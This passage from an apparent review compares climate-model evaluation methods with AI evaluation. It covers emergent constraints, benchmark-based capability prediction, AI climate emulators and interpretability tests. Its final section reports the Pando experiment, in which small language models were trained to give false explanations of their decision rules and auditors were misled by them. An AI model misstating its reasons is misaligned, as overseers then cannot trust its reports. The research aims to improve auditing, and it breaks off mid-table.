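All these calculations assume that the real world lies on the same line as the models, with the same scatter. Williamson and Sansom object that this treats the Earth as one more climate model. If every model lacks some process, the real relation might have a different slope, and comparing the models would not reveal it. They consider the assumption indefensible if anyone can name even one missing process that affects the result.

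Their remedy is to let the real line differ from the models' line and to state by how much. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the real slope could differ from 3 by about 1, with the intercept unchanged. At an observed value of 0.5, this adds an error of about 0.5, which raises the total uncertainty from 0.58 to about 0.77. If the real world could also lie twice as far off the line as the models do, the uncertainty would be about 1.2.

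Nobody can calculate these allowances from the models, so scientists have to judge them from their confidence in the physics. A very small allowance may be reasonable for the snow constraint, because satellites observe the same process every spring. It is harder to justify a small allowance for a relation nobody can explain. Simpson and colleagues accept that they made the usual assumption and could not test it. They are somewhat reassured that models with revised physics still followed the same relations. That is fair, but a process missing from both generations of models would not have disturbed the agreement.

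### Estimates that disagree

Constraints on the same quantity should give compatible answers, but the published ones often seem to conflict. Studies based on tropical clouds, humidity and mixing tended to put climate sensitivity at about 4°C, and two of them gave 3°C as a lower limit. Cox and colleagues estimated 2.8 ± 0.6°C, which implies a probability of about 60 per cent that the true value is below 3°C, so their estimate and that lower limit cannot both be right as stated.

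Part of the conflict arises because many early studies understated their uncertainty, leaving out the scatter around the line or the error in the observation. When Schlund and colleagues calculated all 11 constraints from CMIP5 in the same way, the best estimates ran from 3.0 to 3.9°C, with uncertainties of 0.6 to 0.9°C, so the ranges overlap a good deal.

Defenders also point out that constraints on different processes needn't agree. One might show that low clouds strongly amplify warming and another that a different feedback is weak, and climate sensitivity depends on both. In 2020, Bretherton and Caldwell combined several constraints statistically. Their best estimate of climate sensitivity was higher than the plain average of the models, and their range was narrower than those from the individual constraints.

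Analysts can safely combine emergent constraints only if they know how far the constraints overlap. Caldwell and colleagues compared 152 pairs of constraints and found 64 significant correlations, when chance alone would give about 15. The four constraints they judged credible all implied a high climate sensitivity, but all four concerned low tropical clouds and two shared a mechanism. Treating them as four independent measurements would make the result look much more certain than it is.

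### When one response can predict another

Most of the constraints above relate a future change to some feature of the present climate. Another type relates two responses to the same forcing, such as the changes in temperature and rainfall as carbon dioxide rises. Ragone and Lucarini (2026), in *A mathematical framework for dynamic emergent constraints in climate science*, worked out when this is possible. Researchers usually assume that one response is a constant multiple of the other at every moment. Ragone and Lucarini show that this is a special case of

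$$\Delta Y(t)=\int_0^t G(s)\,\Delta X(t-s)\,ds$$

where *G*(*s*) is the weight given to the value of *X* a time *s* earlier. Suppose the weight is 0.6 for the current decade and 0.4 for the previous one. If *X* rose by 1 unit and then to 2, the predicted change in *Y* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If *X* had already reached 2 a decade earlier, the prediction is 2.0. The present value of *X* is the same in both cases, so an ordinary constraint would miss the difference.

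For some pairs of quantities, calculating *Y* also requires future values of *X*, so *X* can't be used to predict *Y*. Averaging over longer periods sometimes solves this problem.

Ragone and Lucarini tested this on a Max Planck Institute model. They estimated *G* from 20 runs in which carbon dioxide suddenly doubled, then used it to predict runs in which carbon dioxide rose gradually. With averages over 10 years or more, global temperature predicted global rainfall almost perfectly, but rainfall predicted temperature only with averages over about 20 years or more. Temperature was also a good predictor of the Atlantic overturning circulation, but the circulation was not a good predictor of temperature over any averaging period.

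A researcher could use such a test to rule out some predictors before searching for correlations. The theory also implies that a quantity that predicts one response well will usually predict others well. Ragone and Lucarini think this may be why researchers have found so many constraints with no obvious physical link. However, they tested the theory within a single model and have not yet shown that the same weights hold across models. Cox and colleagues' constraint failed because it relied on a similar assumption.

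### Predicting AI capabilities from benchmark scores

AI researchers fit similar lines across AI models. They relate many models' scores on benchmarks that take few resources to run to their scores on a test that is harder or takes more resources, then use that relation to predict another model's score on the test. In 2024, for example, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about 100 publicly available language models to relate scores on standard benchmarks to more complex abilities, such as carrying out tasks as an agent.

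Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 models follow the line

$$\text{tasks completed (\%)} = -40 + \text{benchmark score (\%)}$$

with a residual of 8 points. A new model scores 95 ± 2 on the benchmark, so the prediction is that it will complete 55 per cent of the tasks. The uncertainty is √(8² + 2²), or about 8 points, before allowing for error in the line.

Williamson and Sansom's objection has less force here, because the thing to be predicted is another AI model. Researchers can also eventually run the harder test and see whether they were right, which no one can do with a projection for 2100. But developers most want predictions for their newest models, which often score higher than all the models used to fit the line. If the 30 models averaged 60 on the benchmark with a standard deviation of 10, the error in the line would raise the uncertainty from 8 to about 10 points. Even that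 figure assumes the relation stays straight, which it can't do indefinitely because no model can complete more than 100 per cent of the tasks. Researchers often fit an S-shaped curve for this reason.

Data mining is at least as easy with AI benchmarks as in climate science. Someone who compares 40 unrelated benchmarks with one ability should expect about two correlations to be significant at the 5% level by chance. A greater difficulty is that few benchmarks are unrelated. Larger and newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so scores in chemistry might predict scores in tax law only because both rise with training compute. Such a relation may work well for forecasting the scores of the next, larger model, but it would be a poor guide to what happens if a developer trains a model on extra chemistry. To test whether the two scores are more directly linked, researchers could compare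 models of similar size and age, or change the training of one model and see whether both scores move.

Related models also tend to share errors, so they are not fully independent data points. Twenty leaderboard entries built from eight base models may provide little more evidence than eight independent models, and a correlation of 0.5 across eight models would not be significant. A fair test would exclude all of one developer's models when fitting the line, then use the line to predict their scores. Leaving out one model at a time makes the test too easy if close relatives of that model remain in the data.

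The relation can also change between generations, as it did between CMIP5 and CMIP6. A new training method might improve performance on long tasks without raising benchmark scores much, or the reverse. Developers may train towards a popular benchmark, which raises the score without improving the ability it used to indicate. Real improvement can also make a benchmark useless for this purpose, because once every model scores between 95 and 98 per cent, the benchmark can no longer separate them. The wave constraint lost its power in a similar way when modellers corrected the worst waves.

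If a model's coding benchmark score predicts that it will complete 70 per cent of the tasks and its reasoning benchmark score predicts 50 per cent, each score may reflect a different part of what the tasks require. Researchers could fit a single prediction to both scores, but they would need a larger number of independent models to do it reliably.

Regressions of this kind suit abilities that testers have already measured in many AI models. They are much harder to use for the behaviour that most worries safety researchers, such as rare misconduct in real use. Each climate model simulates a future, which gives scientists a value of *y* for that model even though the real future is unknown. An AI model's benchmark scores come with no matching record of how it will behave in untested situations, so researchers may have no *y* values to use in a regression.

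## AI weather and climate models put through climate tests

Neural networks that simulate the atmosphere offer the most direct way to try climate scientists' evaluation methods on AI. Their internals are as hard to interpret as a language model's, but they output temperatures, winds and rainfall, which instruments also measure. Evaluators can therefore use the same tests almost unchanged.

Most of these networks take the state of the atmosphere at one moment, predict the state a few hours later, and repeat the step with their own prediction as the new input. Developers usually train them on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (a "reanalysis") that combines observations with a physical weather model. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) report that such networks now rival conventional forecasts up to about a month ahead. But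 training optimizes for accuracy over a few days at most, while a climate simulation has to get the statistics of decades right. For ACE2, a network from the Allen Institute for AI, the version with the lowest short-range error did not necessarily have the most accurate climate.

### Eight models in one experiment

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reports the first phase of an intercomparison of AI models, patterned on the 1989 comparison of atmospheric models. Each model receives the observed sea surface temperature and sea ice from October 1978 to December 2024 and simulates the atmosphere. Groups had to train on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, which left 2015 to 2024 as a test. They also had to run each model five times, to show roughly how much the results vary by chance.

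Six groups submitted eight models with very different designs. Google's NeuralGCM keeps conventional equations for the movement of air and learns the rest. NVIDIA's cBottle generates separate snapshots of weather consistent with a given sea temperature, and MD-1.5, from the University of Maryland, advances a month at a time. Under the protocol, groups were asked to make their models' weights public and provide output in CMIP's format.

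### Carbon dioxide as a clock

The protocol barred groups from using carbon dioxide concentration as an input to their networks. The concentration rises steadily through the training data, so a network could use it to identify the date and memorise when the major El Niños happened, without learning how the atmosphere behaves. Such a network would reproduce the training period well, but the memorised dates would not help it simulate 2050.

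Without carbon dioxide as an input, the networks can learn the effects of greenhouse gases only through the warming of the sea. The AIMIP version of ACE2, called ACE2.1-ERA5, warmed too slowly even over the years it was trained on. A similar version that did receive carbon dioxide captured the warming trend, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input probably explains the difference.

However, a network that receives carbon dioxide as an input can match the trend and still have learned the wrong cause for it. The 2026 review by Beucler and colleagues describes a version of ACE2 trained on a conventional model's simulation of recent decades. Researchers then let the sea warm as observed but held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level. The air temperature the network simulated rose unrealistically little, which suggests that it had learned to treat carbon dioxide as the cause of warming that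 came from the sea.

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a network estimates the warming of the air as

$$\Delta T = a\,S + b\,C$$

where *S* is the warming of the sea and *C* is the rise in carbon dioxide, both scaled to go from 0 to 1 over the training period. If the true values are *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, the air warms by 1.0. A network with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.7 also gives 1.0, so no score on the training period can separate the two. With *C* held at 0, the right answer is 0.9 and the network gives 0.3.

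Another version of ACE2, coupled to a simple ocean model, was trained only on climates that had already settled at a fixed level of carbon dioxide. When researchers suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide, the model's atmosphere reached its final, warmer climate within about 90 days, long before the ocean could have warmed to match, which violated conservation of energy.

The developers fixed much of this by adding simulations in which sea temperature and carbon dioxide varied independently. The retrained network separated the two influences better, including in combinations it had not seen, and did about as well as the earlier versions on the tests where each of those had done best. This fix depended on a conventional model, which can simulate any combination the developers want, whereas the two rose together in the real record. A network trained this way can also inherit the conventional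 model's errors, so the tests show that it matches that model, not necessarily the Earth.

### How well the networks reproduce the recent past

Most of the AIMIP networks had smaller biases than GFDL-CM4, the conventional model that did well on cloud feedbacks earlier. The comparison favours the networks because Henn and colleagues measured the biases against ERA5, the data used to train the networks but not GFDL-CM4. It also covers only the training years, because the GFDL-CM4 simulation ends in 2014. In the test decade, the networks' biases tended to grow, and most of the networks were too cold.

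They also reproduced the atmosphere's response to El Niño well, with slightly smaller errors than GFDL-CM4 in most cases. For most quantities other than rain, they tended to underestimate day-to-day variation, typically by 2 to 10 per cent.

In *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models*, Pallotta, Duan and colleagues (2026) applied a wider set of standard diagnostics to ACE2 and three versions of NeuralGCM, using the PCMDI Metrics Package, which scientists have mainly used to evaluate CMIP models. ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM had errors in average climate comparable to those of CMIP6 models. The comparison covered 1981 to 2013, and this version of ACE2 was trained on data from 1940 to 2020, so the comparison did not test ACE2 on new data.

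Rainfall was harder to simulate. ACE2's map of average rainfall had a correlation of 0.93 with observations and a typical error of 0.8 mm a day. For NeuralGCM-evap, a version of NeuralGCM whose rainfall has to be inferred from the water budget, the correlation was 0.63 and the typical error was 2.6 mm a day. But NeuralGCM-evap did best on a diagnostic of the Madden–Julian oscillation, an eastward-moving cluster of tropical storms. The diagnostic divides the strength of eastward-moving rainfall fluctuations by that of westward-moving ones. The observed ratio in winter is 2.49. NeuralGCM-evap gave about 2.5, ACE2 gave 2.05, and NeuralGCM-precip, another version of NeuralGCM, gave 3.52.

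An evaluator who looked only at that ratio would have chosen the model with the worst rainfall map. A ratio can be right when both parts are wrong by the same factor, so a correct ratio is weak evidence that NeuralGCM-evap simulates the oscillation correctly. ACE2, by contrast, put the yearly variation in rainfall in roughly the right places but made it about 56 per cent too large.

Some standard tests were uninformative for these models. Both ACE2 and the original NeuralGCM matched the observed El Niño index with a correlation above 0.95, but only because the experiment prescribes the sea temperatures used to calculate it. Pallotta and colleagues therefore left El Niño out of their detailed assessment. They also trained a separate neural network to estimate sea-level pressure, which neither model outputs, so an error in that quantity could come from the model under test or from the network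 used to estimate it.

Conventional evaluation software is designed for models that run stably, but some of the AI models did not. ACE2 ran stably for decades. Only three NeuralGCM-evap runs stayed stable to the end of 2014, and no NeuralGCM-precip runs did, so some of the results for these two versions come from short simulations or from only a few.

### Warming the sea by 2 and 4 degrees

AIMIP's hardest test repeated the simulation with the sea surface 2°C and then 4°C warmer everywhere. Conventional models and theory both predict that the air over the ocean should warm by about as much as the water, and that land should warm more, partly because it has less water to evaporate. The networks' results varied widely. The table omits the coarser of the two NeuralGCM entries, which shares its simulated atmosphere with the one shown.

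| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land when the sea is warmer | Sea temperature supplied over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM-HRD | Closer to ERA5 | Warms more than the sea | Merged with land values |
| DLESyM | Closer to ERA5 | Warms more than the sea | Interpolated, then warmed too |
| ArchesWeather | Closer to ERA5 | Warms, but no more than the sea | Fixed value |
| ArchesWeatherGen | Closer to ERA5 | Warms, but no more than the sea | Fixed value |
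| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Too weak | Cools | Merged with land values |
| cBottle-1.3 | Too weak | Cools | Fixed value |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Cools | Fixed value |

Henn and colleagues call the cooling implausible and looked for a cause in the last column. Sea surface temperature has no value over land, so each group had to fill in values there. A network given a much warmer ocean next to unchanged values over land might well respond oddly. But the cause is still unknown, and the filling method can't fully explain the cooling, because ArchesWeather used fixed values and did not cool the land, while ACE2.1-ERA5 cooled it without using them.

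The three networks that cooled the land are also the three that warmed too little in the test decade. If the two faults were unrelated, the chance of both occurring in the same three of seven models would be 1 in 35. This is only weak evidence that the recent trend can be an early sign of worse failures in a hotter world, because the two ArchesWeather models share an architecture and nobody predicted the pattern beforehand. DLESyM also had an advantage, since its training data ran to mid-2016 and included part of the test decade.

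Nobody has observed an Earth with a uniformly warmer sea, so there are no observations to check the warmed runs against. Scientists can reject a result that contradicts well-established physics, such as land that cools, but they can't rank the results that remain. If one network warmed the land by 1.3 times as much as the sea and another by 1.5 times, comparing them with GFDL-CM4 would only show which was closer to that model, which has errors of its own. A network that fails when the sea is warmed by 4°C could still be useful for seasonal forecasts in today's climate.

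In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose a test with known answers. They train a network on the cooler season and test it on the warmer one. To check whether performance on this test predicts performance under climate change, they trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rainfall from temperature, water vapour and the height of a pressure level. They then trained the same designs on 1979–1988 and tested them on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that performed better under the change of season also performed better under the change of climate.

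This test resembles the snow constraint, which used spring to learn about the coming century. It is easy to run and uses real data, but it was checked against a climate shift much smaller than 4°C. Carbon dioxide levels also barely change with the seasons, so a network that doesn't separate the effects of carbon dioxide from those of sea temperature could still pass.

### The three tiers of ClimateBench v2.0

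*Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues, 2024) called for idealised tests with well-understood answers for AI models, and for a trusted independent party to compare the models regularly. AIMIP provided some of these tests, but it was not independent, because its lead author both evaluated the models and trained one of them, ACE2.1-ERA5. That model did badly on warming, so there is little sign of favouritism.

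*ClimateBench v2.0*, the source of the aerosol test described earlier, sets out broader tests for conventional, AI and hybrid models. The first tier consists of pass-or-fail checks on basic physics. For example, a model must keep the planet's energy close to balance when nothing is forcing the climate to change, and it must account for all its water. After carbon dioxide quadruples, the simulated land must warm more than the ocean, and the Arctic must warm at least 1.5 times as much as the global average. The allowed range for climate sensitivity is very wide, at 1 to 7°C, because it is meant to catch only broken models.

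The second tier scores models against observations made after 2015, which AI developers must keep out of their training data. The third tests them on three past climates, the oldest from 127,000 years ago. It also includes perfect-model tests, in which AI models must train on a conventional model's simulated past and then predict its simulated future.

The observations since 2015 are more informative than the shortness of the period suggests. In an idealised calculation that treated one climate model as the real world, adding the years 2015 to 2025 roughly halved the variance of the estimated warming by 2050, which cuts the typical error by about 30 per cent. The extra decade helped to distinguish high sensitivity with strong aerosol cooling from low sensitivity with weak aerosol cooling, two combinations that had matched the twentieth century equally well. But nearly all of this information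 is in the total amount of global warming. *ClimateBench v2.0* therefore uses that amount to identify models that are inconsistent with the record, but not to rank them.

Of the 60 CMIP6 models assessed for the first tier, only seven had every required input. The other 53 had missing inputs, often because some tests need experiments from specialised comparisons that most groups never joined. Only eight models had the run that quadruples carbon dioxide with prescribed sea conditions, and only 12 had the run driven by aerosols alone. Many models also failed individual tests, notably those on energy balance and aerosol forcing. Some of these failures reflect known faults, but the limits for other tests may be too strict.

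A model is exempt from a test if it isn't designed to produce the quantity being tested. For example, a network that doesn't predict winds isn't tested on whether its winds fit its pressure field. This is reasonable in a new area of research, but it gives simpler models fewer tests to pass. The scorecard lists which tests applied, and a reader would need that list to compare two models that both passed.

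### Networks with built-in conservation laws

All the tests so far treat the network as a black box. In some cases, researchers have been able to change one part of a network and see what it does.

In *Achieving Conservation of Energy in Neural Network Emulators for Climate Modeling* (2019), Beucler, Rasp and colleagues trained neural networks to replace a climate model's cloud formulas. Such networks do not automatically conserve energy or water. The forcing from carbon dioxide is only a few watts per square metre, so an energy leak of that size could obscure it. The networks learned from detailed simulations of clouds on an ocean-covered planet. From 304 numbers describing a column of air, they predicted 218 numbers describing how clouds and radiation change it.

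The team compared three designs. The first was an ordinary network that minimised its mean-squared error (MSE). The second also paid a penalty *P*, the mean-squared violation of four conservation laws:

$$L = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)\,\text{MSE}$$

A larger *α* gives the laws more weight. The third design built the laws into the network, which predicted only 214 of the outputs and used fixed layers to calculate the other four from the laws. For example, if a column loses 5 mm of water vapour and 2 mm of it stays in the air as cloud, a fixed layer sets the total rain and snow to 3 mm.

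The researchers then tested all of them in the training climate and on an ocean 4°C warmer. Errors and violations are in W²/m⁴:

| Design | Error, training climate | Violation, training climate | Error, 4°C warmer | Violation, 4°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear formula | 295 | 28 | 747 | 265 |
| Ordinary network | 156 | 458 | 633 | 300,000 |
| Penalty, *α* = 0.01 | 154 | 125 | 471 | 2,000 |
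| Penalty, *α* = 0.5 | 177 | 5 | 496 | 470 |
| Built-in laws | 169 | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 567 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |

In the training climate, the ordinary network had almost the lowest error but by far the largest violations. The square root of 458 is about 21, so its budgets were typically wrong by about 21 W/m² in a single column at a single moment, though these errors may partly cancel over the globe. In the warmer climate, it had the largest error of the four networks. Someone who checked only its error in the training climate would have missed the violations, which were a warning sign.

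In the warmer climate, the network with built-in laws satisfied them almost perfectly, but both penalised networks had smaller errors. Every network's error grew to about three to four times its earlier size. Conservation constrains only the total, so the parts can still be wrong in ways that cancel, as they were in the climate models with compensating errors.

Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2019) also support this reading in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems*. They found that building in conservation laws raised average error by only about 3 per cent and improved predictions of the total heating and moistening in a column, but not of its individual components or of rainfall. They warn that obeying these laws does not guarantee good results far outside the training data, such as in the tropics of a warmer climate.

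O'Loughlin and colleagues count the built-in version as component-level understanding, because people can point to the layer that makes the network conserve energy. They consider this a firmer basis for trust than a penalty, which they compare to correcting a climate model's output afterwards. The layer does explain why the budgets balance, but it doesn't explain most of the error in the warmer climate. That error came from the learned part of the network, and nobody had identified its cause.

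Researchers also disagree about whether to build in physics at all. Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, a white paper for the US National Academies, argue that for large models, checking the results against physical laws after training is more important than building those laws in. Scientists know only some of the relevant laws well enough to impose them, and imposing those has not consistently made networks more accurate or stable.

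### A fault traced to the shape of the Earth

The clearest repair of a component began with forecasts that broke down. An early AI weather model used a Fourier neural operator, a network whose central step is

$$\mathcal{K}[u]=\mathcal{F}^{-1}\big[\kappa\cdot\mathcal{F}[u]\big]$$

Here *u* is a field such as temperature. The Fourier transform 𝓕 splits it into waves of different lengths, the network multiplies each wave by a learned weight *κ*, and the inverse transform recombines them. This lets distant places influence one another in a single step. But according to O'Loughlin and colleagues, the model became unstable in forecasts longer than about 10 days.

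Its developers suspected that the Fourier transform was at fault. An ordinary Fourier transform treats a map of the world as a flat rectangle whose opposite edges join. This is correct for the eastern and western edges, but the top edge is a single point, the North Pole, and the transform joins it to the South Pole. Errors therefore built up near the poles.

In *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023) replaced the flat waves with spherical harmonics, the equivalent waves on a sphere. The new network ran stably for a simulated year (1,460 steps), compared with 25 days for a similar network with the flat transform. After six months, the flat versions' temperature maps of Antarctica had visible artefacts, while the new network's map had none.

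The researchers predicted the fault from geometry, replaced the flat transform and saw the instability largely disappear, which is good evidence that the transform caused it. An attribution map would have helped little, because the fault lay between the input and the output. But people chose the transform and wrote it down, so it is more like a climate model's parameterization than like the learned weights that make up most of a network.

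The repair also solved only the problem it was meant to solve. Several weather and climate models now use the spherical version, according to *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026). Two of them, ACE2.1-ERA5 and MD-1.5, are among the three AIMIP models in which the land cooled when the sea warmed.

### Looking inside weather models

Interpretability researchers can compare a weather model's features with outside records of the weather, an advantage they lack with language models. If a feature seems to represent tropical cyclones, they can check whether it is active where and when real cyclones occurred.

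Kelp and colleagues describe a 2025 study by MacMillan and Ouellette, who used sparse autoencoders to find features in GraphCast, Google's weather model. Some features were active for tropical cyclones, atmospheric rivers (long bands of moist air) and widespread rain. Others encoded geography or the model's own grid. Geographical features can be useful because forecasts depend on where the mountains are, but they would be a fault if the network used location as a shortcut for something that will change, such as where storms usually form.

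Researchers could test whether the network uses its cyclone feature by weakening the feature and seeing whether the forecast storm weakens too. They could then compare the result with real storms by checking whether the winds and central pressure change together in the same way. Kelp and colleagues recommend making causal tests on internal features a central priority and say that such work has barely begun in Earth science.

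Simpler methods have produced some encouraging results. FuXi-S2S is an AI model that forecasts several weeks ahead. Its developers used gradients to identify which sea temperatures had influenced its forecast of the 2022 floods in Pakistan. These included temperatures in the central Pacific and the western Indian Ocean, which fits what scientists know about the event. But this result is only an attribution map for a single flood.

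Microsoft's Aurora model, after extra training on air pollution, forecasts individual pollutants well up to five days ahead. Sunlight and chemistry link two of these, nitrogen oxides and ozone, but Hu and colleagues (2026) found that Aurora did not preserve the link. Accuracy scores had not revealed this fault. The researchers found it by testing how the model's outputs relate to each other, but they would need to examine the network's internals to learn what it had used instead.

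The AIMIP models would be good candidates for this test. Three of them cool the land when the sea warms, an error nobody has explained. Others avoid it, and all of them can be run on the same warmed sea. Researchers could record a network's activations as the sea warms, find the states that change most over land, and restore those states one at a time to their normal values. If restoring one stopped the land from cooling, that would locate the fault more precisely than any comparison of the eight designs has.

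## Experiments on whether internal evidence predicts behaviour

Finding a suspicious state inside a network, or a faulty process in a climate model, is useful to an evaluator mainly if it helps predict what the model will do in conditions nobody has tested. Researchers in both fields have checked whether it does in cases where they can find out the right answer. In AI, internal evidence has predicted behaviour well when researchers already understood the mechanism and could alter it, but has helped much less when they had to discover the mechanism by reading activations.

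### The perfect-model test

Climate scientists can test a projection method on simulated worlds. In a perfect-model test, they pick one climate model and treat its simulation as the real world. They give the method only what an observer would have today, such as that model's simulated temperatures up to 2014. The method then predicts the rest of the century, and they compare the prediction with what the chosen model simulated. They repeat this with each model in turn, leaving the chosen model out when they build the method.

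Suppose a method multiplies past warming by the average ratio of future to past warming in the other models. With three invented models, the test would look like this:

| Model treated as the real world | Past warming (°C) | Average ratio in the other two | Predicted future warming (°C) | Simulated future warming (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| E | 1.0 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.60 |
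| F | 1.2 | 2.55 | 3.06 | 2.88 |

The average error is about 0.1°C, so the method looks good. The 17 per cent improvement from Brunner and colleagues' weighting method, mentioned earlier, comes from a test of this kind.

A fair test must exclude inputs that reveal the answer. In *GCMagicc v1*, Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues (2026) describe an emulator, a fast program that imitates climate models. It normally receives global temperature from a simpler climate model. For their perfect-model experiment, they removed that input, which would have revealed how much the world warms, and retrained the emulator on the historical run of one climate model at a time.

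A method that fails on simulated worlds should probably be rejected, but one that passes every round can still fail on the real Earth, because the Earth is not another climate model. Williamson and Sansom made this point about emergent constraints. If the Earth has warmed by 1.0°C so far, the method above predicts 2.5°C of future warming. But suppose all three models leave out a process, such as the release of greenhouse gases from thawing permafrost, that adds another 0.5°C. The error would then be more than four times the average error in the test. Meinshausen and colleagues also point out that collections of climate models consist of their developers' best guesses and don't systematically explore what could happen.

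### Predicting which answers will be correct

AI researchers can run a more direct test, because they can give a language model unfamiliar prompts and mark its answers. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a mechanism found on familiar prompts could predict when a model would answer unfamiliar ones incorrectly.

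The researchers start from an account of how the network solves a task, expressed as a few variables. For example, the prompt "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to" should continue with "Anna". According to the account, the network computes whether the answer is the first or second name, then outputs the name in that position. The position is a causal variable because changing it should change the answer.

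To locate this variable, Huang and colleagues look for directions in the network's activations that carry it. The swaps described earlier replace a whole internal state *h*. This method replaces only the part of *h* that lies along the chosen directions:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The rows of *Q* are the directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Suppose there is a single direction, (0.6, 0.8). Along it, a base state of (1, 2) has a value of 2.2 and a source state of (5, 0) has a value of 3. The swap raises the base state's value by the difference, 0.8, giving (1, 2) + 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.48, 2.64), and changes nothing else about the state. An automatic search adjusts *Q* until such swaps change the model's answers as the account predicts. For instance, if the answer to the source prompt is the second name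 in that prompt, the swap should change the model's answer to the base prompt from "Anna" to "Ben".

Once the researchers have the directions, they can check a new prompt, such as one with names from another language. They take the position state from the new prompt, insert it into several familiar prompts that the network answers correctly, and count how often the output is the name that the position implies. If this happens in 9 cases out of 10, the new prompt scores 0.9. Huang and colleagues call this method counterfactual simulation. A low score suggests that the network has not computed the position properly, so its answer to the new prompt is more likely to be wrong.

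They measured success with the AUC-ROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC-ROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Huang and colleagues used five tasks, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The first was the names task. The others were PriceTag, which asks whether a price lies between two bounds; RAVEL, which asks for facts; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; and UnlearnHP, which tests whether the model follows an instruction not to use its knowledge of Harry Potter. They made two changes to each task that should not affect how to solve it but lowered the model's accuracy. The table gives the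 AUC-ROC for one change per task. "Confidence" is based on the probability the network gives its own output, and the probe uses activations at the end of the prompt.

| Task and change | Confidence (best version) | Probe | Counterfactual simulation (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| PriceTag, with another currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| RAVEL, with other worked examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
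| MMLU, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| UnlearnHP, with longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changed tests and raised the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent over the earlier baselines. This is good evidence that knowing a mechanism can help predict failures on unfamiliar inputs.

The method works only if researchers already have a correct account of the mechanism. Huang and colleagues used accounts that earlier researchers had proposed and verified, and the method's advantage shrank where the account was incomplete. On unaltered MMLU questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below the 0.810 for confidence. MMLU questions on law and algebra have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the account covers only a small part of what the network must do to answer them.

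Knowing that a state affects the answer is also not enough to predict whether the answer is correct. Some early-layer states strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the network computes them whether or not its final answer is right.

The checks might also be less useful in practice than in these tests. Half the answers in each test set were wrong, whereas a model in everyday use might be right 96 per cent of the time. At that rate, 1,000 answers would include 40 wrong ones. A check that flags 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones would flag 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 192 of the 960 right ones, so only about one flag in seven would point to an error.

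### Planted rules and the elicitation confounder

Usually nobody has a verified account of the mechanism, and the evaluator hopes that a tool will help to find one. It is easy to overestimate how much the tool helped. For example, an auditor may use a sparse autoencoder to discover that a model rejects loan applications from one postcode, when asking the model might have revealed the same thing. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this the elicitation confounder.

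They express it as a limit on how much any tool can add:

$$0\le \text{Acc}(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here *D* is the set of answers the auditor has already seen, *V* is the model's own explanation and *W* is the tool's output. Acc is the highest accuracy achievable with the given information when predicting the answer *Y* to a new input *X*. *I* measures how much the tool's output reveals about *Y* beyond the other information. If *I* is 0.02 nats, the gain in accuracy from using the tool cannot exceed √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the explanation already gives the whole rule, *I* is zero and no tool can improve the accuracy.

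To control for this, Zhong and colleagues trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, each to follow a different decision rule. The models decided whether to buy a car, watch a film or class a request as a policy violation. Each input had ten fields, and each rule used one to four of them.

A simplified rule might class a request as a violation if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Consider a request with low oversight, no logging and a risk of 90, from an unauthorised user with a trust score of 22, and with a complexity of 85. The model says yes. What it says next depends on its training:

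- Models in the first group learned only to answer.
- Models in the second group learned to give the true reason as well.
- Models in the third group learned to give a false reason based on other fields, for example that the user is unauthorised, the complexity is above 80 and the trust score is below 50.

The false reason fits this request. But if the user were authorised, with a trust score of 95 and a simple request, the model would still output "yes", while anyone who believed its explanation would expect "no".

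An AI agent then saw ten of each model's answers, wrote down a rule and used it to predict 90 others. Some agents also got the model's explanation or the output of one interpretability tool. The table gives their average accuracy in per cent:

| What the agent saw | No explanation trained | True explanation trained | False explanation trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
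| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Plus gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Plus logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

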